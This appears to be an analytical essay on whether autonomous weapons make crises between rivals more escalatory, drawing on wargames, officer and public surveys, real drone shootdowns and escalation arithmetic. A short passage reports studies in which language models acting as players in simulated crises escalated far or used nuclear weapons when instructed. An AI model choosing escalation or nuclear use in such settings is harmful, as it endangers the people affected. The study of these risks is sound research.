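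Leaders may also have autonomous weapons but refuse to let them act without human approval. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes playing in a Hoover Institution wargame about a confrontation over Taiwan. The players, who included congressional staffers and China specialists, took the roles of senior Chinese military leaders. They could switch on an AI system that would coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area and fire on threats by itself. Every group kept the system in a mode that required human approval, however dangerous the crisis became. Because the players were in Washington and were deciding how to defend crewed ships, the game is weak evidence of whether Chinese leaders would send machines on probes. But it suggests that people become cautious about autonomy when a mistake could start a war.

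### One side or both

Altmann and Sauer argue that the escalation mechanisms they describe would make crises less stable when both sides have autonomous weapons. These mechanisms "would not take effect" against a rival without such weapons.

Part of this claim is almost true by definition, because one side's weapons software cannot trigger the other's if only one side has any. The claim is less convincing about the temptation to attack first with cheap swarms, which would be greatest against a rival that has none. Johnson describes a weaker nuclear state that fears losing its nuclear weapons to a drone swarm and feels pressure to use them first. It could feel that pressure whether or not it had drones. A crisis may therefore also be dangerous when only one side has autonomous weapons, though it would probably lead to fewer clashes between machines.

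One side may not be the only one with autonomous weapons for long. Altmann and Sauer note that autonomy consists largely of software, which is easy to copy or steal, and that the number of countries developing armed drones rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016. Leys, however, expects only the most advanced militaries to build autonomous weapons that could challenge the United States in the near or medium term. China and Russia might be among them. Competition could also push a reluctant country into giving its weapons more autonomy. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States did not intend to delegate lethal decisions to machines but might have to reconsider if a competitor did.

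The two sides' weapons could still be very unequal. A country with a few hundred simple loitering munitions and one with thousands of coordinated aircraft would both count as having autonomous weapons, but they would not face the same risks. An argument that assumes two equal rivals is therefore hard to apply to the United States and China, or to India and Pakistan.

### More incidents, each less dangerous

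Leys forecasts that crises over disputed territory may become "more likely but less dangerous" because patrols would be more frequent and the public would react more calmly to each collision. But Leys also warns that the extra patrols could multiply the risk, since neither side fully knows what the other has deployed or how their systems will interact.

Another of Leys's scenarios ends much worse than the ramming over the South China Sea. During a period of tension, an autonomous American aircraft identifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and fires first. The clash destroys both machines and the records that might have explained their behaviour. Each government blames the other, and a war begins. The first clash kills nobody in either scenario, but the two differ in the level of tension beforehand and in how each government explains what happened. The absence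 of deaths is therefore not enough to keep a crisis under control.

Whether the total danger rises depends on how many more incidents there are and how much safer each one is. If each incident has a chance p of escalating and there are n incidents in a year, the chance that at least one escalates is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose two rivals have four incidents a year between crewed aircraft, each with a 2 per cent chance of escalating. The chance that at least one escalates in a year is 7.8 per cent. Now suppose they switch to uncrewed aircraft and the chance per incident falls to 0.5 per cent. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the risk for autonomous weapons.

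| Type of aircraft | Incidents a year | Chance that each escalates | Chance of at least one escalation in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 4 | 2% | 7.8% |
| Uncrewed | 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Uncrewed | 16 | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| Uncrewed | 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Uncrewed | 20 | 0.4% | 7.7% |

The rivals are safer than before with ten uncrewed incidents but in more danger with twenty, even though each incident is only a quarter as risky. To keep the total risk of twenty incidents at its earlier level, the risk of each would have to fall to about 0.4 per cent. As a rough guide, if incidents become four times safer, the rivals can have about four times as many before the total risk exceeds that level.

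Governments could not easily learn from experience which row of the table applied to them. Even after a hundred incidents without escalation, the true chance of escalation could still be nearly 3 per cent per incident, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That is higher than the chance for crewed incidents in the example. Leaders who had seen a hundred harmless clashes would probably feel sure the risk was far lower.

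The formula assumes that one incident has no effect on the risk of the next, but real incidents may well affect each other. After several losses, a government might decide that its rival is running a deliberate campaign, put its forces on alert and become readier to retaliate. If the risk per incident started at 0.5 per cent and rose by 0.05 percentage points each time, twenty incidents would carry a yearly risk of about 18 per cent. But the two militaries might also learn to handle collisions calmly, which would lower the risk over time.

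Shared software breaks the assumption in a different way. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that all the machines share a fault that makes each incident 5 per cent likely to escalate, and that no incident escalates without the fault. The average risk is still 0.5 per cent per incident, but the yearly risk from twenty incidents is now 6.4 per cent, lower than for the crewed aircraft. But if the fault is present, the yearly risk is 64 per cent, and the governments may not discover the fault until an incident escalates.

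The calculation also treats every escalation as equally bad. Leys could be right about "less dangerous" if escalations are less likely to lead to major war when they begin with the loss of a machine. Suppose that one in ten escalations leads to a major war when the first incident killed a pilot, but only one in twenty when it destroyed a machine. Four crewed incidents a year would then carry a risk of major war of about 0.8 per cent, and twenty uncrewed ones about 0.5 per cent, so the rivals would face a lower risk despite having more small confrontations.

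### What wargames have tested

Johnson argues that the effect of military AI on stability will depend as much on what states believe about it as on what it can do. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, by Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias, tested a related idea in early 2023 with 29 human players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised the fictional Green State in a crisis with Purple State, which had a maritime dispute with Green's treaty ally, Orange State. Both Green and Purple had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability.

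The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups, whose briefings differed only in the intelligence on Purple's AI. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its military and national security institutions. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it in making decisions. Purple's moves followed a script that became more aggressive in each of three rounds, whatever the players did.

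In the first round, players chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Knowing about Purple's AI made no statistically significant difference to the mix of options they chose or to how forceful their choices were on average. But players who knew about the AI chose the mildest options more often, while those who didn't know about it preferred moderately forceful ones that might reveal what Purple could do.

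Purple then attacked an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing up to 20 of Orange's personnel and four Green advisers. In the third round, Purple launched much larger conventional strikes, hitting Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Players who knew about Purple's AI did not differ significantly from those who didn't in which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, or in how likely they thought their response was to cause nuclear escalation. But in the third round, the players who knew about the AI responded with more limited strikes, while the others chose stronger conventional attacks, hoping that a show of force would stop the fighting.

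This result counts against the idea that both sides will expect mild responses. Rivals usually hide their military software, so real leaders would be more like the players who lacked information, who responded more forcefully. But this was the only statistically significant difference among about six comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of finding at least one significant difference would still be roughly one in four.

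The findings of no difference are weak evidence too. With about 15 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only very large effects, and the players discussed the crisis with each other, so their choices were not fully independent. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a similar result on nuclear risk from a much larger wargame about a different technology. Among its 580 players, uncertainty and fear about cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to strike first.

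CSIS concluded that the balance of AI capabilities was unlikely to affect how much escalation risk players perceived. The experiment doesn't really support that, because it varied what players knew about the AI of their rival, Purple, but never compared a rival with AI to one without it. It also covered AI throughout a national security system, not autonomous weapons specifically, and people in the scenario had already died by the second round. CSIS recommends further games that include a rival with no AI, one with more AI, and more players from outside the United States.

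CNAS (2024) and the Hoover Institution ran a game that came closer to a case where both sides have autonomous weapons. It was set in the South China Sea six years in the future. The United States sent an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines, and both it and China had large fleets of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines, some controlled remotely and others run by AI. The experts who played concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its uncrewed craft even if China refused to. Because both countries had these fleets throughout, the game could not show whether the players would have acted differently if only one country had them.

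A direct test would put similar teams through the same crisis under four conditions: neither side has autonomous weapons, only the first does, only the second does, or both do. The teams would say what response they expected before deciding whether to probe. No wargame or formal model published in 2025 or 2026 appears to include this comparison.

Some recent work has used AI models as the players in simulated nuclear crises. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models often escalated a long way. For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson ran a few games between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The AI players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. A game testing what changes when both sides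 have autonomous weapons would therefore need to give the players the same goals in every condition, or the instructions might affect the results more than the weapons do.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test problems for language models, includes a scenario in which two rivals each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or rush to deploy them. Both are better off if both accept limits, but each fears being the only one to do so. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to rush. The danger of mutual deployment is a premise of the scenario, so the models' answers cannot show whether that danger is real.

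The closest real case may be the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan. Keating calls it probably the first conflict between nuclear-armed rivals in which both sides used weapons with some AI. Such weapons are a much broader category than autonomous weapons, and a single conflict cannot show whether either government took more risks because the other had similar technology.

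## How states respond when a drone is shot down

The four-step argument depends on governments responding mildly when they lose only a machine. Researchers have tested this claim more thoroughly than the rest of the argument, but almost entirely with remotely piloted drones. In most of the cases they studied, only one side risked losing an uncrewed aircraft.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) hypothesizes that a state that loses a drone in a crisis will retaliate less severely than if it had lost a crewed aircraft, and calls this remote-controlled restraint. The paper gives two reasons. First, a government that has lost people may destroy the missile batteries that made the attack possible, to prevent another. Losing a drone is a smaller harm, so the government has less need to weaken the rival's forces and less justification for doing so. Second, angry people want to punish whoever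 hurt them and will run greater risks to do it, and the loss of a machine makes them less angry. A government can also deny that it lost a drone, which is difficult when a rival is holding the pilot.

Governments may hold back after losing a drone mainly because the loss is small or mainly because nobody died. If the small loss is the main reason, they should retaliate harder when the drone is rare or expensive. The drone's price should matter much less if they hold back mainly because nobody died.

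### The Dakastan wargames

Lin-Greenberg tested the hypothesis in the 2017 wargames, which had 28 players in seven teams. Half the players had experience in air defence or drone operations. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

In the scenario, Dakastan, a fictional American ally, has a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. Katunian forces fire a surface-to-air missile at an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator, a remotely piloted drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12 Liberty and that its crew of four had died. The scenario was otherwise identical, and Lin-Greenberg assigned the players at random.

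None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three crewed-aircraft teams did. One drone team moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened economic sanctions and planned to give future drones a fighter escort. A third chose a diplomatic protest, a higher state of alert and another reconnaissance flight. The fourth chose a show of force near the disputed region.

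The teams that lost a crew accepted much more risk. Two planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies, although they knew this would violate international law. But the teams also tried to limit the violence. One chose to hit military hangars because it expected few casualties there, and another chose a single missile site, which it would hit from Dakastan's side of the border.

Seven teams is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be due to chance. If aircraft type made no difference and three teams would have chosen strikes anyway, random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed-aircraft group only once in 35 times.

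The discussions support the practical mechanism better than the emotional one. All three crewed-aircraft teams wanted to weaken Katunia's forces, and no drone team did. Two of the crewed-aircraft teams also seemed to want to punish Katunia, with one Army colonel declaring that "the gloves are off". The drone teams joked about things like sending Katunia a bill for the Predator. But both groups talked mostly about costs, deterrence and escalation. Military training may have discouraged players from speaking openly of revenge, so anger could have mattered more than the notes show.

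Lin-Greenberg predicted that the drone teams would worry less about looking weak, but three of the four raised that concern, as did two of the three crewed-aircraft teams. The drone teams took the attack seriously and looked for a way to deter another one without using force. According to Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, one of them had even agreed to destroy the missile site before changing its mind for fear of escalation, so a rival that had counted on a mild response from that team would have narrowly avoided a strike.

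All the players took the American side and faced a script instead of an opposing team, so Katunia could not surprise them, exploit their restraint or answer their strikes. The players were also military planners, who may care less about public opinion than a president does. Lin-Greenberg recommends repeating the games with civilian officials and with players from other countries. Including foreign players seems especially important here, because what an American government expects in a crisis with China depends on how it thinks Chinese leaders would respond.

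### When the pilot survives

The MC-12 had a crew and the crew died, so comparing it with the Predator does not separate the effect of having a crew from the effect of deaths. Lin-Greenberg separated these effects in a survey of 158 American officers. Some read that a rival had shot down a drone, and others that it had shot down a crewed aircraft whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. They chose among doing nothing, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force and a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, officers wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

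The dissertation's 78 officers and 1,609 members of the public answered a similar question about a rival shooting down either a U-2 spy plane or a remotely piloted Global Hawk in international airspace. The table combines the public's answers about weak and strong rivals.

| What the rival shot down | Officers: show of force or strike | Officers: strike | Public: show of force or strike | Public: strike |
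|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft, pilot died | 81% | 57% | 47% | 27% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 68% | 26% | 50% | 21% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 53% | 32% | 36% | 16% |
| Remotely piloted drone | 37% | 21% | 20% | 8% |

About 400 members of the public answered each version of the survey, so the gap in public support for a military response between the rescued-pilot and drone versions is fairly reliable. Only 19 to 21 officers answered each version, and the same gap among them amounts to three people. The larger survey of 158 officers makes the officers' result more believable.

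Lin-Greenberg suggests that people see an attack on a crewed aircraft as proof that the rival is willing to kill. If the pilot survives, they attribute it to luck. Israel's response in February 2018 fits this explanation. The pilot of the F-16 that Syria shot down survived, yet Israel went on to destroy more than half of Syria's air defences, according to Alnajar's review of Lin-Greenberg's later book. If the explanation is right, states should show the same restraint when an autonomous weapon without a crew is attacked, since the attack does not show a willingness to kill anybody aboard.

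About a fifth of the officers, however, chose an airstrike even when the aircraft shot down was a drone, and one lieutenant colonel wrote that whether the aircraft had a crew "should be immaterial to the policy response". A forceful response is less likely when no one was aboard, but a government that counted on a mild one would be taking a considerable risk.

### Real shootdowns

Two Russian losses in 2015 come close to a natural experiment. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into Turkish airspace. Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. In November, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, imposed sanctions and moved to halt Russian tourism to Turkey.

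The two incidents differed in more than the presence of a pilot, although Inkstick Media's *Ladder Theory* calls them "a grim A-B test". The jet was the second loss in two months, so Russia might have responded more strongly to it even if it had been another drone. Russia was also already bombing rebels in Syria, so it could easily hurt Turkey's allies there without attacking Turkey, a NATO member.

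During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and China shot down dozens of American military aircraft, some with crews and some without. The United States generally refused to acknowledge the loss of a drone, even after a rival had paraded the wreckage through its capital. It responded more strongly when it lost crewed aircraft, but usually with no more than a sharply worded diplomatic message. When North Korea shot down a Navy reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 Americans, the United States mobilised large forces but did not strike. Because states have also shown restraint after losing crewed aircraft, a quiet response to a lost drone does not prove that a pilot's death would have started a war.

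In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone worth about $130 million. President Trump called off planned airstrikes, and the United States carried out a cyberattack instead. Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard. The case suggests that the lack of a crew can lead a state to respond with more restraint, even when the drone is very expensive, though the United States came close to bombing Iran.

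One case involved two nuclear powers. In March 2023, a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators brought it down in the sea. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador, published video of the encounter and kept flying drones in the region, but did not retaliate with force. This fits the theory that states respond with more restraint when they lose a drone than when they lose a crew, though nobody can know what the United States would have done if a crew had died. It also had other reasons for caution, since it was trying to help Ukraine without getting into a war with Russia.

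The response was different in February 2019, when one nuclear power shot down another's crewed aircraft. After Indian aircraft bombed what India said was a militant camp in Pakistan, Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. India's national security adviser reportedly threatened missile strikes, but Pakistan released the pilot and India did not carry out the threat. The pilot's capture made the crisis more dangerous, but it also let Pakistan ease it by releasing him. A country that has shot down a drone can return the wreckage, but that would probably do less to satisfy an angry public.

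Events in 2026 fit the hypothesis less well. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and sporadic fighting continued after a ceasefire in April. At the end of May, Iran shot down an American MQ-1 drone over international waters. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, announced strikes in response to Iranian actions that "included" the shootdown. According to its *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026), American fighter aircraft destroyed air defences, a drone control station and two attack drones that were threatening ships.

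On 8 June an American Apache helicopter went down near the coast of Oman, and the United States blamed Iran. Rescuers reached both crew members within about two hours, Task & Purpose reported, but Trump wrote that the United States must still respond. The next day American forces hit air defences, control stations and radar sites near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. and Iran exchange strikes after Apache helicopter is downed* (2026). Iran then fired missiles and drones (Brennan, *Iran live updates*, 2026).

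The loss of a drone and the loss of a helicopter whose crew survived both led to airstrikes on similar kinds of target. This is a counterexample to the idea that states do not use force over the loss of a machine. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they use less force, because CENTCOM was responding to several Iranian actions in May and the two sets of strikes may have differed in size.

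The comparison with 2019 may be more informative. Both cases involved Iran and the United States, with Trump as president and the drone flying near Iran. The United States held back in 2019 after losing a Global Hawk but used force in May 2026 after losing an MQ-1, which costs a fraction as much. The biggest change was that the two countries had fought a war in between. An airstrike would have been a major step in 2019, but by 2026 it was one more exchange in a conflict that had not fully stopped. The remote-controlled restraint hypothesis is about crises short of war, and it may apply much less once fighting has started.

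Iran also lost a drone that year, before the war, when an American fighter shot it down on 3 February as it approached the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln. Negotiations planned for later that week were still set to go ahead, according to Naharnet's *US jet downs Iran drone but talks still on course*. Iran appeared to show restraint, but it might have done the same if the aircraft had been crewed, because it was facing a much stronger opponent.

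Governments may choose drones for missions where they expect little trouble, which would make drone losses look less dangerous than they are. Lin-Greenberg replies that states also fly drones in tense places, such as the East and South China Seas and the Baltic region. This only partly answers the objection, because governments could still use drones for the less sensitive missions within those regions, and a handful of incidents cannot rule that out.

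### Rivals may shoot at drones more readily

Leaders who expect a mild response to the loss of a drone have less reason to hold their fire when one approaches. Lin-Greenberg's dissertation calls this amplified aggression and tests it by putting Americans in the position of the side deciding whether to shoot.

One survey described an adversary's attack aircraft approaching a coalition base in the Middle East and ignoring radio calls. Half of the 78 officers surveyed were told it was a crewed Su-25 jet, and the rest that it was a remotely piloted Shahed 129 drone. When asked for the strongest response they thought appropriate, 51 per cent of the drone group would shoot the aircraft down, compared with 10 per cent of the jet group. Among 303 members of the public, the figures were 36 and 9 per cent.

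The seven wargame teams faced a similar problem, with a Katunian attack aircraft 30 minutes from an air base that American forces used. The three teams that faced a crewed jet looked for innocent explanations, such as a pilot who was defecting, lost or unable to use the radio. They planned to respond in stages, starting with fighters to escort the jet away. The four teams that faced a CH-4 attack drone were quicker to assume it was hostile and often skipped stages. One fighter pilot pointed out that warning shots were little use with nobody aboard to see them. Only one of these teams discussed whether shooting down the drone might escalate the crisis, while another called it a "turkey shoot".

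Three of the four drone teams sent fighters to look first, so not all of them were eager to shoot. But their reasoning left fewer chances for the encounter to end peacefully. It also made mistakes more likely, since a drone can get lost or have a radio fault just as a jet can.

The surveys allow a rough estimate of how the two effects combine. Suppose the chance that a state shoots down an intruder equals the share of officers who would do so, and the chance that the owner retaliates with an airstrike equals the share who chose that response. For a drone, the chance of both is 0.51 × 0.21, or about 11 per cent. For a crewed aircraft whose pilot dies, it is 0.10 × 0.57, or about 6 per cent. The public's answers give about 3 per cent for the drone and 2.5 per cent for the crewed aircraft.

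On these figures, milder retaliation does not make up for the extra shootdowns. The calculation is crude, because survey answers are not probabilities and only four officers chose to strike over a drone. The surveys also described different situations, one with an armed aircraft nearing a base and the other with an unarmed spy plane in international airspace. And because the harshest option in the retaliation survey was a limited airstrike, officers could not choose a much larger response to a pilot's death. A strike over a drone might still be easier to contain. But the calculation shows why evidence of mild retaliation is not enough to conclude that drones make crises safer.

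Lin-Greenberg's book *The Remote Revolution* (2025) combines this research with histories of American reconnaissance in the Cold War and of Israeli operations. Lin-Greenberg argues that drones lead states to use force more often but make each confrontation less likely to escalate.

Alnajar's main criticism is that Lin-Greenberg studies one incident at a time and never works out whether more frequent but milder clashes add up to more violence or less. The objection is fair, and the rough calculation above suggests the answer is not obvious. Alnajar also points to Lin-Greenberg's concession in the book that drones reduce the "bargaining range", the set of settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting.

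Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each of them, and each correctly thinks it has an even chance of winning a fight. If each would suffer losses worth 20, each expects to gain 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so both would accept any division that gives each of them at least 30. If drones cut those losses to 5, each expects 45 and will not accept less. A deal is still possible, but smaller misjudgements can prevent it. Suppose both sides are overconfident and put their own chances at 60 per cent. With losses of 20, each demands at least 40, and they can still agree. With losses of 5, each demands at least 55, and no division can satisfy both. The problem is greater when both sides have drones, because drones then reduce losses on both sides.

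### Repeated losses

Lin-Greenberg's experiments ended after a single shootdown. He expects repeated attacks to bring harsher responses, particularly if the losses make it hard for a military to operate, and thinks a country with few drones would reach that point sooner.

Restraint could also end before the losses do much military damage. One of the drone teams in the Dakastan game threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. If Katunia had then shot down a second Predator, the team would have had to carry out the threat or reveal that it had been bluffing. A mild response to the first loss can therefore make the second more dangerous, because the government has promised to do more next time.

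The Cold War shows that restraint can last for years, but Washington could keep many of its drone losses out of public debate then. A government today may find that harder, since the country that shot down the drone can post video of it online within minutes. The conflict with Iran is less encouraging, because the strikes in May did not end the shootdowns. CBS News' *Iran downed at least 2 unmanned American aircraft in recent days* cites officials who said in mid-September that Iran had brought down at least two MQ-1s within days. Force had not deterred Iran for long, and the United States was still willing to fly drones where Iran could shoot them down.

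A better experiment would have the same teams lose a second and third drone, with an opposing team deciding whether to keep shooting. It could show whether players get used to the losses or run out of patience.

### From piloted drones to autonomous weapons

Neither kind of machine has a crew, so losing one should cause less anger whether software or a distant pilot was in control.

The comparison is weaker when the machine's technology is worth protecting. Players in the Dakastan game saw the Predator as old and disposable, and two teams left the wreckage where it fell. But an officer on one of the drone teams said that losing an extremely sensitive aircraft could justify sending special forces or bombing the wreck. An advanced autonomous weapon might well be that sensitive, because a rival that recovered its software could learn how it chooses targets and how to fool it. A state that lost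 one might then send people into the rival's territory.

The reconnaissance aircraft in the game was also unarmed and in friendly airspace, so the players had no doubt that Katunia was the aggressor. An autonomous weapon might have fired on someone before the other side destroyed it. Each government could then believe it was responding to an attack, and if the weapon had killed people, its lack of a crew would do little to calm the victims' country.

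The drone teams' reasons for rejecting strikes may not hold when both sides have autonomous weapons, either. A fighter pilot on one team worried that an airstrike would kill Katunians and provoke a larger response. In the game, the obvious target for retaliation was a missile site with people around it. If Katunia had been flying autonomous weapons, the team could have shot one down instead and killed nobody. Players who refused to bomb a missile site over the loss of a Predator might have readily approved that.

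## Signals and speed when machines face machines

Shooting down a drone lets a government answer an attack without killing anyone. But because the government sacrifices so little by doing this, the rival learns little about how far it would go. A rival that decides the government isn't serious may push harder, and a move that looked low-risk can end in a larger confrontation. The danger may also be greater than leaders think because two groups of machines could start fighting before anyone knew why.

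### Troops whose deaths would commit a government

Threats are hard to believe in a crisis because a government that would never fight gains as much from a convincing threat as one that would. A costly signal is an action that shows resolve because a bluffing state would not take it. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, describe two kinds. A state can spend money and effort that it will not get back, for example by moving an army to a border. It can also make it harder for itself to back down, as when a president makes a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking.

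A small garrison on an ally's border, known as a tripwire, is expensive to maintain and makes staying out of a war much harder. The strategist Thomas Schelling observed that a few American troops on allied soil could not stop a mass invasion but, "bluntly, they can die", and that a president could hardly do nothing after their deaths.

Leys imagines machines taking over this job. A congressional report recommends withdrawing American soldiers from the Korean Demilitarized Zone, the strip between North and South Korea, and replacing them with autonomous sentries. Doves and hawks in Washington both accept the report's claim that the sentries would be at least as effective. South Korea welcomes the sentries but wants the soldiers to stay. The South Koreans know that if North Korea destroyed a line of robots, an American president could choose not to respond, with little political damage, so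 they might build up their own forces, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

Leys considers two ways around the problem. The United States could keep soldiers beside the machines, which might even make its commitment slightly more credible. Or it could program the sentries to attack North Korean targets and cut off contact with American commanders once enough troops had crossed the zone, so that nobody could call the sentries back. That would restore the commitment by taking away the president's choice, but a software fault or a large North Korean exercise could then start a war.

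Only the United States has autonomous weapons in this scenario. If North Korea had them too, it could attack the sentries without risking its own soldiers, so it would lose little by testing the American commitment with a small attack. The sentries would make that test more tempting, even if they defended the border well.

### Whether cheap weapons can carry a threat

Amy Zegart argued in 2018 that a threat can be more believable when the state making it would lose little by carrying it out. A state that can keep up its strikes for months without losing anyone has little reason to give up, and its target knows that. Sterbenz and Trager agree, but only for disputes where the target can do little damage in return.

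Their reasoning starts from a simple condition. A state is willing to fight if

pv − c > 0

A state expects to gain pv − c from a war, where p is its chance of winning, v is the value of what it would win, and c is what the war would cost it. In an invented example, v is 100 and p is one half, so fighting is worth 50 before costs. The state expects to lose 50 among its own forces if it sends soldiers and 5 if it sends machines. A weak opponent could do another 10 in damage either way, so using machines lowers c from 60 to 15. The state would therefore fight with machines but not with soldiers, and having machines gives the opponent good reason to believe its threat.

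If a nuclear-armed opponent could inflict losses of, say, 5,000, and autonomous weapons cut the other losses of war from 50 to 5, the total falls only from 5,050 to 5,005. The threat of war is then as hard to believe as ever. Moving autonomous weapons towards the front proves little in that case, because a bluffing government could do it as easily as a determined one. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect nuclear powers to keep relying on tripwires and other signals that a bluffing government would be less willing to send. They also think that a willingness to risk lives will become a stronger signal as fewer people die in battle.

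A government that sent only machines into a disputed sea, and found that its rival didn't take them seriously, might add a crewed destroyer to show its resolve. That would put sailors at risk in an operation that had looked safe because no crew was involved.

Sterbenz and Trager mainly analyse a state with autonomous weapons facing one without them. Their conclusion about nuclear powers should still hold when both sides have these weapons, since it depends on how much damage the other side can do and not on which weapons it sends first. But it concerns threats of a major war. Zegart's argument may well be right about smaller threats, even between nuclear powers. "We will shoot down any drone that crosses this line" is easy to believe because the state making the threat would lose little by carrying it out. However, a rival might believe this and still doubt that anything worse would follow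 if it went further.

Uncrewed craft could also be useful for making small, credible moves. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) suggests that they might serve as a stabilising "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a response stronger than a protest but weaker than sending a crewed force. This seems plausible as long as both governments agree on where that response falls on the ladder.

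A state may find it harder to signal that it wants to stop fighting than to make threats. In a war between human commanders, one side may slow its attacks to hint that it is ready to talk. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary by Burgess Laird, warns that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to attack. They might also mistake a show of strength for preparations to strike. Commanders could prevent some of these errors by ordering their own machines to pause, unless jamming had cut off communication with them.

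### Two swarms at close range

Speed can make the perception of low risk wrong even if both governments understand each other well. Altmann and Sauer describe a severe political crisis in which each side has deployed a swarm of autonomous weapons near the other's. The trouble could develop like this:

1. Sunlight glints off an aircraft, and software in the first swarm registers the flame of a rocket launch.
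2. The first swarm responds within a fraction of a second, either by dodging or by firing.
3. The second swarm detects sudden movement or real shots and fires back.
4. The first swarm now has genuine evidence of an attack and fires again.

Only the first step involves a mistake. After that, each program could be doing exactly what its designers intended.

A human supervisor would have very little time to intervene. If the swarms were 2 kilometres apart and flew towards each other at 50 metres per second each (180 kilometres an hour), they would meet in 20 seconds. Altmann and Sauer estimate that people need a few minutes to deliberate.

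Whether one mistaken shot grows into a battle depends on how strongly each side's software replies. If each shot draws 0.8 shots in return on average, the exchange ends after about five shots in total. If each draws 1.5, the tenth round of replies will contain about 58 shots and, at two seconds a round, come 20 seconds after the mistake. Restraint by one side can be enough to prevent this escalation. If the first side fires two shots for every one it receives but the second fires only 0.4, the exchange still ends, because 2 × 0.4 is less than 1. However, the restrained side will probably lose more machines, and neither government knows how many shots the other's software will fire in reply.

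Altmann and Sauer think nobody could test an encounter between two militaries' autonomous weapons beforehand. Neither military would have the other's software, and even the software's designers could not foresee every interaction. Leys adds that a perfectly predictable weapon would be easy to defeat, so militaries have a reason to accept some unpredictability. Experience may not help much either, since both sides will keep replacing their systems with new ones that behave differently.

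There are also reasons to expect fewer mistakes. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that commanders fear their own swarms shooting at each other, which gives them a selfish reason to keep people involved. Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait before returning fire. Human pilots are not very safe either. In 2001, according to Breaking Defense, a Chinese fighter pilot, Wang Wei, collided with an American EP-3 spy plane. Wang died, and the EP-3 had to land on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China held its crew.

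A battle between swarms could end without becoming a war, because the machines would eventually run out and, if they hit nothing with people inside, both governments could stop there. The danger is that leaders would learn within a minute that they had lost several hundred aircraft and that, according to their own system, the enemy had fired first. The evidence that states respond mildly to losing a drone comes almost entirely from the loss of single aircraft, so it may be a poor guide to how they would respond to losing a whole force.

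### The stock market and the Soviet false alarm

Altmann and Sauer support their case with feedback loops that have already occurred between civilian programs. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. Nobody had bought the book by the time one of the sellers noticed. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was more serious. High-speed trading programs helped drive down American share prices until circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too sharply, stopped the fall.

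These cases are good evidence that programs can together produce a result none of their owners wanted, but much weaker evidence of how often weapons would do so. Trading programs trade with each other all day, so their faults tend to come to light. Altmann and Sauer report that small crashes and interventions occur daily, and that authorities have improved safeguards since 2010. Two rival swarms might never meet at full strength until a crisis, so their owners would have far less chance to find the faults.

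The most important difference between financial markets and militaries is that markets have circuit breakers. An exchange can halt all trading at once, so no trader loses by stopping, but no authority can make two rival militaries stop together. Either one could program its own swarm to pause, but if the other side kept firing, the paused swarm would be an easy target. A military loop would therefore probably be harder to stop than the comparison with markets suggests.

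A better-known safeguard, in nuclear early warning, is a person with time to think. In 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko early-warning system showed an incoming American nuclear attack, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction to his superiors instead (Horowitz 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). Altmann and Sauer mention other false alarms, including ones caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds and a training tape loaded by accident. In every case they describe, people checked again and held back. They had time to do this because a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber took hours.

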